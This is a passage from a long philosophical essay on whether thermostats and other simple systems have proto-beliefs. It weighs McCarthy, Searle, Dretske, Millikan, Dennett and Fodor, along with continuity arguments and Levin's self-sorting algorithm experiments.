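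The door is harder to exclude. Its mapping has only two entries and correctly predicts that the door stays "confident" until the next push. The best objection to attributing beliefs to it is that describing the door as open or shut is just as short and predicts just as much. But the same objection applies to the one-bit machine, and Orseau and colleagues' comparison suggests that it nearly applies to the thermostat. No setting of these two requirements clearly admits thermostats and clearly excludes doors. A further requirement could separate them, for example that the system act to bring about some condition, since a thermostat does this and a door does not. But that requirement concerns goals, and a system can meet it without having beliefs.

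A test based on prediction alone excludes even fewer systems. When physicists at Argonne National Laboratory floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field, the spheres joined into snakes. A snake that had picked up a plastic bead swam around erratically, collecting loose spheres and speeding up as it grew. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) uses these swimmers as an example of a system whose physics is fully understood but which people can hardly help describing as a hungry predator. This description correctly predicts that the swimmer will take more spheres. But a hungry animal should also slow down once it has had enough, and the swimmer only speeds up. For beim Graben, predictability from the intentional stance is necessary but not sufficient for being a true believer.

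*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a more generous view, arguing that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it really is an intentional agent. The argument is plausible where the ascription explains something that a mechanical description would miss. But it gives little support to the claim that thermostats have proto-beliefs, because even in the most favourable of these calculations, the agent description only does as well as the mechanical one.

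Economy and prediction also don't help determine what a simple system's belief is about. The one-bit machine behaves the same way whether we read it as 90% or 70% confident, and whether the belief concerns the room or only the sensor. Virgo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the wider context might determine which reading is correct, for example if a device's designer intended one of them or evolution selected for it. The content of a machine's beliefs would then depend on its origin, and no test of its present workings or behaviour could reveal that content.

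## Whether a machine's states mean anything to the machine

A thermostat works the same whether we take its state to be about the room or about its own sensor. If its state is about the room, that seems to be because of the people who put the thermostat on the wall. John Searle thinks the state has no meaning apart from what people give it, so the position of the contacts means something to the householder but nothing to the thermostat.

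### Searle's reductio

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacks what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He treats McCarthy's claim that thermostats can have beliefs as a sign of how far this view has gone wrong. His main argument against the claim is a reductio ad absurdum, in which he assumes the claim is true and derives a conclusion that its defenders cannot accept.

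1. A science of the mind has to explain what distinguishes things that have minds from things that do not.
2. The distinction has to lie in the things themselves. If it lay in the eye of the beholder, anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.
3. Suppose that a thermostat has beliefs in exactly the sense in which we and our families have them.
4. Then most of the other machines in the room, such as the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch, have beliefs in that sense too.
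5. Minds are then everywhere, and strong AI cannot explain what distinguishes them from thermostats and livers.

Searle also says, more briefly, that the study of the mind starts with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He admits that he gives no argument for this, and it will not persuade McCarthy, who disputes the claim about thermostats. The reductio could trouble even someone with no opinion about thermostats, because a theory on which everything has beliefs can't explain what is special about believers.

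McCarthy rejects step 4. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a draft of the commentary published with Searle's paper as *Beliefs, Machines, and Theories*, he says he never held that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He thinks we may usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only when this is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and the beliefs must also satisfy conditions like those in his 1979 paper. He says thermostats are "sometimes such systems".

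This is a fair answer to the objection that minds would be everywhere. A light switch registers nothing except the finger that moves it and has no goal, so it does badly on McCarthy's criterion of rational action. But his answer is hard to reconcile with step 2, because a householder and an engineer know different things about the same heating system. McCarthy would have to say that what a person knows about the machine affects only whether the ascription is useful, and that the machine itself determines whether it is legitimate.

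Step 5 is also open to doubt. A theory on which every object has some weight can still explain the difference between an anvil and a feather. If belief comes in degrees, a theory might explain the difference between people and thermostats in the same way. Searle anticipates this move for understanding. He understands English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all, and he insists that a computer understands a story no more than he understands Chinese. He says the same of a car and an adding machine. If the same goes for belief, the proto-belief claim is false, but so far Searle has asserted this without arguing for it.

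Searle denies that a thermostat has beliefs, and he asks readers to think hard for a minute about what that "hunk of metal on the wall" would need to have real ones. A real belief has propositional content and conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be the case for it to be true. It also has a direction of fit, meaning that the believer should adjust it to the world rather than the reverse. Beliefs can also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious.

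Most of this list is less damaging to McCarthy's view than it looks. Every belief has content, conditions of satisfaction and a direction of fit, but McCarthy could say that his thermostat has a crude version of each. Anxiety, dogmatism and superstition are ways people hold beliefs, and a creature that held every belief with the same calm confidence would still have beliefs.

### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

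Searle does not object when people say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that an automatic door knows when to open. He thinks our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally extend our own intentionality to them. He therefore accepts something close to the usefulness claim, but thinks it proves nothing about the tools.

In his reply to the commentaries on his paper, John Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which belongs to actual mental states, from ascriptions of intentionality that depend on an observer. The German sentence "Es regnet" has no mental states, but it means that it is raining because German speakers use it to say so. Many philosophers prefer John Haugeland's word "original" to Searle's "intrinsic", and they call the meaning of words, maps and gauges "derived".

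In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle separated intrinsic and derived intentionality from "as-if" intentionality. A man who says "I am thirsty" reports a state that is intrinsically about drinking. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" has derived meaning. If he says his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it looks or behaves as if it wanted water, and nothing in the lawn is about water. Searle thinks anyone who ignores this difference will end up saying that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom.

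The thermostat seems to have a little of both lesser kinds of meaning, derived and as-if. The "20" printed beside its lever has derived meaning, and so perhaps does the angle of its coil, since a technician can read the temperature from it. For Searle, its *belief* that the room is cold is only as-if. Derived meaning is real, but having it does not make something a believer. A map of Paris is about Paris and may be wrong about it, yet nobody thinks the map has beliefs. Defending the proto-belief claim therefore takes more than showing that the coil's angle means something.

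Searle would add that the meaning has to be the thermostat's own. He believed that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones, though he said he did not know how to demonstrate it. Someone could reject this connection between intentionality and consciousness and still require a meaning that doesn't depend on the thermostat's users.

Searle uses his best-known argument, the Chinese room, to argue that running a program does not make a machine's states mean anything to the machine. A man who reads only English sits in a room and follows rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. To people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he does not know what they mean. A thermostat hardly runs a program, so Searle's variation with a robot is more relevant. The characters now come from the robot's camera and the man's answers move its limbs,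 but he understands no more than before. Searle concludes that a causal connection with the world, which a thermostat's coil also has, does not supply meaning either.

Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle had called it absurd to suppose that a man and a set of water pipes could understand Chinese together. Donald Walter, a brain researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the example of a thermostat to answer him in one of the 1980 commentaries. Neither a bimetallic strip nor a furnace keeps a room's temperature within limits by itself, but the two together do. Likewise, Searle sees even though neither his retinas nor his optic nerves do.

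Walter is right that a whole can do what none of its parts can do. But anything that holds the temperature steady counts as regulating it, whatever goes on inside, and philosophers disagree about whether believing is also just a matter of producing the right results. Searle thinks it can't be, because too many things would then have beliefs. His stomach has inputs and outputs, the process between them could be described as a program, and food could be treated as information. (He later made a similar point with the wall that supposedly runs WordStar.) Walter's example therefore shows that we can't deny a thermostat beliefs just because its parts have none, but it gives no good reason to think the thermostat has any.

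### What ordinary judgements can prove

Searle relies heavily on the claim that thermostats have no beliefs. The commentator John Marshall suggested that science might overturn this claim, as physics overturned the idea that tables are solid all the way through. Searle replied that physicists discovered something new about the inside of tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. To show that a thermostat had beliefs in his sense, someone would have to discover, for example, that it had a nervous system capable of supporting them.

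This reply overlooks another way in which people could turn out to be wrong. Astronomers came to classify the sun as a star largely because they learned what the other stars were. We know everything about how a thermostat works but much less about human belief, so learning more about ourselves could show that human belief is a vastly elaborated form of what happens in a thermostat. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised a version of this possibility, and Searle answered that even if a future science placed people and thermostats on a continuum, under our *present* concept of belief people literally have beliefs and thermostats don't. That may be true of our present concept, but a defender of proto-belief may want to revise it.

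Researchers can at least test how people apply mental concepts to simple machines. In *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, Levin, Saylor and colleagues gave 23 college students in Nashville a series of scenarios. In each one, students imagined that either a man named John or a Dell computer had an invented property, then judged whether six other things, including another person, a mouse, a robot and a thermostat, had it too.

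Some of the mental properties, which Levin and colleagues call intentional, involved understanding other people. One example was a special rule for predicting what someone will do next from that person's preferences. The nonintentional properties included a limit on how many bits of information an internal process can handle at a time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which students extended a property from John or the Dell to something else.

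| From | To | Intentional | Nonintentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | Computer | 39% | 64% |
| John | Robot | 39% | 45% |
| John | Mouse | 52% | 52% |
| John | Thermostat | 20% | 9% |
| Dell computer | Person | 42% | 45% |
| Dell computer | Robot | 45% | 58% |
| Dell computer | Mouse | 45% | 32% |
| Dell computer | Thermostat | 20% | 37% |

The clearest result is that the students were much readier to give a computer John's way of handling information than his way of understanding people. This difference is statistically significant, but the differences for the thermostat are not. Each student judged only two properties of each kind from each source, so each thermostat percentage is based on 46 answers, and 9% is four of them. The small sample probably explains why the students seemed readier to grant a thermostat John's insight into other minds than his way of storing memories. Levin and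 colleagues call the device a "thermometer" when reporting these figures, although the item on the students' list was a thermostat.

The students generally put the thermostat below the mouse, as Searle would expect. But Levin and colleagues did not ask whether a thermostat believes that the room is cold, and McCarthy never claimed that it can guess what people want. Even a much larger survey with the right question would only show how people use the word "belief". That would help Searle if the dispute were about our present concept, but it would not show whether a thermostat's state and a person's belief are the same kind of thing.

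### A candle under the thermostat

In McCarthy's commentary, an adult tells a child that she can "fool" the thermostat by holding a candle under it, because the thermostat will then think the room is too hot and turn off the furnace. McCarthy thinks this explanation properly uses concepts the child already has. It will certainly teach her what to expect, but fooling something means causing it to make a mistake, and it isn't obvious that the thermostat makes one.

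Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and the room is at 15°C. A candle heats the thermostat's coil to 30°C, so the contacts separate, the heating turns off and the room gets colder. The coil has responded normally to its own temperature. As with a thermostat on a cold windowsill, it is mistaken only if its state is about the room rather than the air around it.

A state that could not be false would not be a belief, so any theory of belief has to explain how such states can be mistaken. Fred Dretske offered an account in *Misrepresentation* (1986) and developed it in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He begins with indication, the relation of smoke to fire or of a tree's rings to its age. Indication doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, since the rings would match the tree's age even if nobody counted them. But nothing can indicate something that isn't true. If a tree grows two rings in one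 year, its rings no longer indicate its age, though they may still mislead someone who counts them.

The coil therefore cannot *indicate* that a cold room is warm. In a house where children might hold a candle to the coil, its angle indicates at most that either the room is warm or something else is heating the coil, which is true even when the candle is heating it in a cold room. If meaning were only indication, the thermostat could never be wrong.

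Dretske's solution is to add function. Slightly simplified, his definition says that a device represents that something is F by being in state G if

- the device has the function of indicating the condition of that thing, and
- it performs this function partly by being in state G when the thing is F.

A device can have a function that it fails to perform, as a blocked drain does. If the coil's function is to indicate the room's temperature, then its angle over the candle falsely represents the room as warm, and McCarthy's child has, in a modest sense, fooled it.

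But people give the thermostat its function. Suppose a householder installs an identical thermostat above a shelf of candles so that the gas will shut off if anyone leaves one burning. The coil now reaches the same angle and represents the situation correctly. A manufacturer could also say that the coil's only job is to register its own temperature and that customers are responsible for keeping candles away, in which case there was no mistake in the first house either. Dretske therefore treats thermostats like fuel gauges. Such a device indicates things independently of us, but what it has the *function* of indicating depends on us, so it can misrepresent something only relative to our purposes. He and Searle agree that a thermostat's meaning is derived, although Dretske argues for this without appealing to consciousness or to what everyone supposedly knows.

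Marine bacteria with internal magnets present a similar difficulty, though nobody designed them. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets lead them down because magnetic north lies partly downwards, but a bar magnet held over the water can lead them up to the toxic oxygen near the surface. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, the bar magnet has fooled the bacteria. If their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly and the bacteria are just unlucky. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple creature settles which description is right. He expected a definite answer only for creatures that can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ways to detect it.

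### What the meaning has to do

Dretske also required that a belief's meaning help explain what the believer does. A soprano's words may have a meaning, but if her high note shatters a glass, that meaning doesn't explain why the glass broke, because nonsense sung at the same pitch would have shattered it too.

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* distinguishes the cause that triggers an event from the cause that set things up so that the trigger would work. The cooling of a thermostat's coil triggers the furnace, but only because an engineer connected them, and she chose a coil because its angle indicates the temperature. So what the coil indicates does help explain why the furnace comes on, but it does so through the engineer, who understood what it indicates and acted on that understanding.

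An animal's internal states can come to control its behaviour through learning, without an engineer to connect them. Suppose a young jay eats a poisonous butterfly and is sick. A state in its brain that registers that wing pattern then starts to make the jay turn away, and it gains this role *because* it registers those butterflies. From then on, what the state indicates explains part of the jay's behaviour. On Dretske's theory, this is how a state becomes a belief, and it gives a fairly exact sense to the idea of a state meaning something to the creature that has it.

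The household thermostat fails this test because it never changes its connections as a result of what happened before. The householder can turn the lever to change the temperature at which the coil starts the furnace, but the thermostat doesn't make that change itself.

### Millikan's selected functions

Ruth Millikan also explains content by function, but she focuses on how a system uses a state rather than on how reliably the state occurs. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she explains a thing's function by its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and produce more animals with hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not a function because the noise did not help.

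Millikan determines what a signal means by asking which conditions allowed users of such signals to benefit from them in the past. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, and a slap is therefore a poor indicator of danger, it still means danger because diving helped beavers only when there was danger.

Millikan's theory works well for the candle. The furnace uses the thermostat's signal, and burning gas serves its purpose only when the room is cold. Closed contacts therefore mean that the room is cold, whatever the temperature of the coil. When the candle opens the contacts in a cold room, the open contacts mean something false. McCarthy's seven criteria don't settle whether the thermostat's belief would be about the room or the sensor, but Millikan's theory gives a reason to choose the room.

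She thinks a tool can get its function without natural selection, either from its maker's intentions or from a history of copying, since manufacturers continue to make the kinds of thermostat that keep houses comfortable and abandon the others. This process depends on customers who want to be warm, but no customer or engineer has to decide what the thermostat's contacts mean.

Millikan's theory is therefore more favorable to thermostats than Dretske's, though it still doesn't imply that they have beliefs. In later work she describes simple signals, such as the beaver's slap, that both report a fact and direct an action. The thermostat's contacts fit this description. She regards such signals as more primitive than beliefs, which can report a fact without directing any particular action. A proto-belief theorist may welcome this result, but would have to show that a human belief is a more complex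 version of such a signal and not a different kind of state that develops from it.

### Controllers that learn or evolve

More elaborate heating controllers come closer to meeting Dretske's requirement. One might have sensors by the front door, in the hall and in the living room. At first, the door and hall sensors have equal control over the furnace. The controller compares the living room's temperature with the setting, and gradually gives more control to whichever of the other two sensors would have kept the room closer to that setting. After a month, the hall sensor controls the furnace because it indicates how warm the living room will be, and nobody at the factory knew that it would do so in this house.

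This is structurally very similar to the jay's lesson. One difference is that the factory decided what counts as success for the controller, which is keeping the living room close to the setting. Dretske could say that the controller has only learned to serve someone else's purpose. But the jay didn't choose its standard either, because natural selection had already made sickness count as failure. So if the controller fails Dretske's test and the jay passes, the reason would have to be that the factory, unlike natural selection, had a purpose in mind.

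Someone could also breed a controller instead of designing one, by generating thousands of random circuits, copying the ones that best held a box at 20 degrees, making small changes to the copies, and repeating this until they had an excellent controller that no one understood. By Millikan's standard, its states would have functions and so could have content, because this history of copying explains why circuits like it exist.

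Dretske would hesitate, partly because the experimenter chose the temperature, but also because he thinks selection explains why a population contains certain creatures, not why one of them behaves as it does. Some moths instinctively dive when they hear a bat. There are so many moths like this because the sound indicates a bat, but an individual moth dives because it hatched with that wiring, and it would have done so even if there had never been a bat in its life. So Dretske does not credit the moth with acting on a belief. Dennett objected that the resulting mechanism might be the same whether the animal or its ancestors did the learning, so it is hard to see why the difference should matter so much.

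All theories that define content by history have an odd consequence, which Donald Davidson illustrated in 1987 with a story about a swamp. Lightning strikes a dead tree and, by coincidence, rearranges its molecules into an exact copy of Davidson. The copy walks to his house and appears to recognise his friends. It has no history of selection or learning, so on these theories it has no beliefs, at least at first. Davidson accepted a similar conclusion, but many philosophers find it incredible. On these theories, a thermostat assembled by lightning would likewise represent nothing until someone put it to use, even if it could regulate a room's temperature perfectly.

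McCarthy instead treats the connection between origin and interpretation as a matter of probability, not as part of what it is to have beliefs. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) says that objects produced neither by design nor by natural selection almost never have an intentional interpretation that is more than trivial. Accidents seldom produce anything that behaves as though it had goals, but if lightning did produce a thermostat, his definition would still give it the usual three beliefs.

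### Dennett on borrowed meaning

McCarthy wrote to thank Dennett for his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. Dennett thought that Searle and Dretske were both looking for a kind of meaning that not even people have.

He starts with a soft-drink machine in the United States that goes into a certain state, Q, whenever someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight would also put it into state Q, and people would call this an error. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin also puts it into state Q. If its new owner wants it to accept quarter-balboas, state Q is now correct when it gets one and mistaken when it gets an American quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Most people will agree that state Q has only the meaning that the machine's users give it, and the same is true of the thermostat that moves from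 the living room to the candle shelf.

In his letter, McCarthy praises Dennett for understanding how the two of them differ from Searle. But he thinks that examples with more than one interpretation are misleading, because they are rare and depend on some symmetry in the case. He thinks a book that could be read as chemistry in one language and as a novel in another is about as likely as a philosopher suffocating because all the air molecules happened to move away from his nose. In notes on Searle from the same year, McCarthy (1986) returns to his comparison with cryptograms and says that a simple substitution cipher has only one solution once the message reaches about 20 letters. He expects the states of a reasonably elaborate robot to have only one sensible interpretation too.

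This may answer anyone who thinks we can interpret complicated machines however we like, but a state's meaning isn't original just because only one interpretation fits. An ordinary chemistry book has only one sensible reading, and its meaning still comes from the people who wrote it and the language they used.

Dennett next imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and arrange to sleep in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, you build a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and change its plans as conditions change. The robot's states will be about power stations, storms and rival robots. Dennett argues that, by Searle's and Dretske's standards, these states will have only derived meaning, because you built the robot to serve your ends.

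Dennett then borrows Richard Dawkins's idea that animals are survival machines for their genes. On this view, we serve our genes as the robot serves its sleeper. If the robot's meanings are derived because someone else built it for their own ends, ours are derived too, and they come from natural selection, which has no thoughts. He accepts this and thinks that people have no more original meaning than the robot, and that we differ from artefacts such as the soft-drink machine only in having much richer meanings.

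Searle's answer follows from his claim, in his 1980 reply to commentators, that there are no intrinsic functions. Hearts cause blood to circulate, but when we say that they are *for* this, we are judging them by our interest in survival, and nature has no such interest. Natural selection therefore has no purposes that could give our mental states their meaning. Searle thinks they get it from what goes on in the brain. He says that he could have exactly his present visual experience of a tree even if no tree were there, provided the right things were happening in his brain. Evolution explains how he came to have such a brain, but he treats that as a separate question from what its states are about.

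On this view, a thermostat would need what Searle calls internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains to have mental states. Searle doesn't say what these powers are and admits that he doesn't know how the brain produces mental states. He leaves open whether other materials could produce them, just as other chemicals might conceivably carry out photosynthesis. His doubt that a metal coil could is reasonable, but his theory gives no way to check except by looking for a resemblance to things we already think have minds.

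Dretske can accept nearly all of Dennett's account except the word "derived". A fuel gauge derives its meaning from people who already have thoughts about fuel. Natural selection has no thoughts from which meaning could be derived, so if it gives an animal's states functions, meaning begins with those functions, and they are as original as anything could be. What an animal learns during its own life is even further from being derived, because its ancestors may never have encountered what it learned about.

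This seems the better answer, since it explains why the chain of borrowing stops with animals, but it doesn't explain why stopping there matters so much. Dennett pressed this point in 1994, while working with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a humanoid robot called Cog. He said that the engineers would not care if someone told them Cog would lack intrinsic intentionality, unless Cog would also blunder about or fail to learn something. If Cog could find a thorn in its finger, recognise that the thorn was bad for it and quickly remove it, it would be hard to persuade the engineers that anything was missing.

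A difference in origin can be real, however, even when it doesn't affect performance. A perfectly forged banknote is still a forgery, although it buys as much as a genuine one. But being designed does not always seem to make something second-rate, which is a difficulty for Dretske. An artificial heart valve really does control the flow of blood, even though engineers gave it that function. If scientists assembled a woman cell by cell to be their accountant, few people would say that her belief that it was raining belonged to the scientists. Searle himself says that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think.

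Unlike the thermostat, the woman would not come to believe something different just because her makers found another use for her. A householder can turn a thermostat's belief about the living room into a belief about candles by moving it to another wall, even though the thermostat works exactly as before. Dennett's enriched thermostat is already much harder to reassign. By this standard, the trouble with an ordinary thermostat is that its states would fit many uses equally well, which would be true even if thermostats occurred naturally.

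## Whether simple states differ from human beliefs only in complexity

Dennett imagined giving a thermostat senses, actions and knowledge a little at a time until it plausibly had beliefs about its room. None of these additions looks large enough to give beliefs to a device that had none. Some people think this gradualness is the best argument for proto-belief, because it requires only that there be no gap between thermostats and people, not a theory of what makes a state meaningful.

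### The continuity argument

1. People have beliefs.
2. A series of small steps connects people with very simple systems, such as thermostats.
3. No step in the series marks a difference in kind.
4. Therefore the simplest systems in the series have proto-beliefs, which differ from human beliefs only in complexity.

Defenders of premise 2 often appeal to evolution. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, discuss what they call the mental continuity claim. On this claim, human mental faculties are physical and help us survive, so they must have evolved gradually, and we should expect to find their precursors in other species. Darwin held that human and animal minds differ only in degree. He thought traits vary continuously, so a faculty without precursors would have needed a supernatural cause. Alfred Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, proposed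 such a cause. Modern genetics gives materialists another option, because a mutation might produce a mental faculty that no earlier species had to any degree. Andrews and Radenovic conclude that continuity is a hypothesis that needs evidence and can't serve as a premise in an argument for animal minds.

Evolution also doesn't connect people with thermostats, because we didn't descend from them. To connect the two, the argument needs a series of possible machines like Dennett's. Jerry Fodor described both kinds of slippery slope in a 1986 passage that Aguilera Dreyse (2013) quotes in *Mindedness*. One runs from people to paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, and the other from computers to thermostats. Fodor wanted to get off the slope, but he thought this required an argument for denying mental representations to some machines and not others.

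The continuity argument resembles the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if we remove 9,999 grains one at a time, this reasoning implies that the last grain is a heap. The reasoning also works in reverse: one grain is not a heap, and adding one never seems to make a heap, so 10,000 grains are not a heap either. In the same way, someone could start from the premise that a thermostat has no beliefs and conclude that people have none.

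Some logicians explain the paradox with degrees of truth. On this view, "this is a heap" might be completely true of 10,000 grains and completely false of one, with each removal making it about 0.0001 less true. Each removal matters little, but together they make the sentence false. Other logicians think there is a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. On either account, small steps can lead from something that is clearly a heap to something that clearly isn't.

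Premise 3 can therefore mean two things. It may mean that no single step turns a non-believer into a believer, which may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The conclusion does follow if the premise means that the states at both ends of the series are of the same kind, but then the premise already assumes the conclusion. Nor does the conclusion follow if the border between believers and non-believers is vague, because a vague border, like that of baldness, still has clear cases on both sides.

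The argument would work if belief were like weight, which every object has to some degree. Its defenders would have to identify something that thermostats and people both have, and show that human belief is only more of it or a more elaborate form of it. They can also ask anyone who thinks there is a difference in kind to say what it is.

### Michael Levin's continuum

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University (not the Levin who surveyed students in Nashville), has made the most developed recent case for placing simple systems and humans on a single scale. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, follow William James in defining intelligence as some competence at reaching goals despite obstacles. A goal, in their sense, is only a target state that a system has some ability to reach in a range of circumstances, so a system can have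 a goal without knowing it. The obstacles need not be in physical space. If someone scrambles a tadpole's facial features, the features still move to roughly the right places as it becomes a frog, and Levin regards this as a group of cells solving a problem in anatomy.

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin places systems on a spectrum of persuadability, ordered by how one can get them to do something different. To change what a clock does, someone has to alter its mechanism. A thermostat is also low on the scale, but it ranks above the clock because it needs only a new setting. Further up, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to reasons.

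Levin argues for the continuum partly from the gradual history of life and partly from bioengineering, which can combine living and artificial parts in so many ways that any sharp line between them looks arbitrary. He also denies that it is always safer to assume a system has little agency, because someone who treats a capable system as a dumb machine may fail to predict or control it. He therefore wants experiments to determine where each system belongs on the continuum. This is close to the usefulness claim, since a system's place depends on which ways of dealing with it work.

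### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang and colleagues looked for unexpected abilities in sorting algorithms, which are short procedures for putting numbers in order. They chose them for much the same reason that McCarthy chose the thermostat, namely that everyone knows exactly how they work. Normally one program controls the whole list. In this experiment each number, which they call a cell, followed a rule of its own:

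- **Bubble:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own value is larger.
- **Insertion:** a cell waits until everything to its left is in order, then swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller.
- **Selection:** a cell aims for a particular position, at first the far left. It swaps with the cell there if its own value is smaller, and otherwise aims one place further right.

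With 100 cells in random order, all three rules sorted the list. Bubble and insertion cells needed about as many swaps as the ordinary versions, while selection cells needed 11 times as many. If comparisons count as steps too, ordinary bubble sort took about 1.5 times as many steps as the self-sorting version, and ordinary insertion sort took about twice as many. Selection cells still took 1.17 times as many steps as the ordinary version.

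Next, the researchers damaged some of the cells. A movable damaged cell never started a swap, but others could swap with it. An immovable one stayed where it was. The table shows the average number of cells, over 100 runs, that were still smaller than the cell before them at the end of a run.

| Rule and type of damage | 1 damaged cell | 2 damaged cells | 3 damaged cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
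| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The self-sorting cells made fewer errors than the ordinary algorithms under both kinds of damage. This is good evidence that local control can make a simple process robust. This robustness doesn't require any cell to have information about the order of the whole list.

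Zhang and colleagues also looked for "delayed gratification", which means moving away from a goal in order to reach it later. James had contrasted magnets, which never go around a piece of wood that separates them, with Romeo and Juliet, who find a way around obstacles. The researchers measured progress by sortedness, the percentage of cells with a larger value than the cell before them. When sortedness fell and then rose, they calculated

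D = (rise − fall) / fall.

The average D for bubble cells was 0.24 with no damaged cells, and rose to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion cells, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, while selection cells showed no clear trend. The researchers conclude that bubble and insertion cells backtrack more when there are more obstacles, and so are not wandering at random.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sortedness can fall while the sorting is going well. Take the list 2, 4, 1, 3. If we count the first number as being in order, sortedness is 75%. Swapping 4 and 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, and sortedness falls to 50%. Two more swaps produce 1, 2, 3, 4, so D is (50 − 25) / 25 = 1. But the number of pairs in the wrong order falls with each swap, from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Every swap by a bubble or insertion cell corrects one such pair, so by this measure these cells never move away from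 the goal, with or without damage. D may really rise with damage, but that is not evidence that the cells accept a loss now for a gain later.

In the most discussed part of the experiment, the researchers gave different rules to different cells in the same list. The mixed lists still sorted completely. A mixture of bubble and selection cells took about 1,741 swaps, compared with 2,449 for bubble cells alone and 1,096 for selection cells alone. When some cells sorted upwards and others downwards, the lists settled at 38% to 74% sortedness.

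Cells with the same rule also tended to cluster during the sort, although no cell could detect which rule another was following. Clustering here is the proportion of cells whose neighbour follows the same rule, and it was 0.5 at the beginning and end. In the control runs, the two groups had different labels but followed identical rules.

| Mixture | Peak clustering | Peak in control runs | How far through the sort it peaked |
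|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

The control peaks are probably above 0.5 because a peak is measured at the moment when chance has produced the most clustering. The differences from the controls are statistically significant over 100 runs, but the difference for bubble and insertion is small.

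Zhang and colleagues suggest that cells with a more efficient rule reach their places sooner and so end up together for a while. Cyclists and walkers who leave town together soon form separate groups in the same way, even if none of them cares who is nearby. The researchers tested this explanation with lists in which each number from 1 to 10 appeared ten times, so that clusters could survive in a fully sorted list. Clustering lasted to the end when one of the rules was selection, which is faster than the other two. With bubble and insertion, which are about equally fast, it peaked early at 0.63. These results support the explanation.

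The researchers nevertheless say that the cells act as though they had a strong affinity for each other, and that clustering may "aim for" a particular value such as 0.69. Critics see no such purpose. *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a March 2026 forum post by vladiim, repeats the podcaster Brett Hall's objection that giving each number its own rule replaces the original algorithm with a group of interacting agents, and that computer scientists have known since Conway's Life that such groups produce surprising patterns. *Truth Bubbles*, an informal follow-up that uses another sorting method, warns that apparent goals may be artefacts of how the program was written. Neither piece offers strong evidence, but the researchers' own test with repeated numbers favours the simpler reading of the clustering.

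Zhang and colleagues agree that there is "no magic" in their results and that everything follows from the rules. They conclude that minimal forms of intelligence can emerge without anyone programming them explicitly. They set aside the question of consciousness and don't claim that the cells have beliefs.

Even if intelligence comes in degrees, it doesn't follow that simple systems have proto-beliefs. Systems may lie on a continuous scale of competence while only some of them use beliefs to achieve it, just as a snail and an aeroplane both have a speed but only the aeroplane flies. Levin's scale would show that a thermostat's state is a simple belief only if it measured belief as well as competence, and philosophers have proposed several requirements for belief beyond competence.

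### Fodor on paramecia and left shoes

To avoid the slippery slope, Fodor argued in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986) that only creatures that can respond to non-nomic properties can have mental representations. A nomic property is one that figures in laws of nature. Light intensity is nomic, and a paramecium swims towards dimmer light because the intensity affects it according to such laws. Being a left shoe is a real property but not a nomic one, because no law of nature concerns left shoes as such. Left shoes vary so much in size, colour and shape that no simple sensor could respond to all of them and nothing else, so a creature that recognises them has to infer what they are from other properties.

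People pass this test easily, and a thermostat fails it because temperature is a nomic property. Honeybees may well pass. Researchers trained bees to choose the card with fewer shapes, and the bees then treated a blank card as having fewer than one. It is hard to see how a law of nature could directly connect a bee's eye with the property of being the card with fewer shapes. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, cites this study as tentative evidence that bees represent abstract properties.

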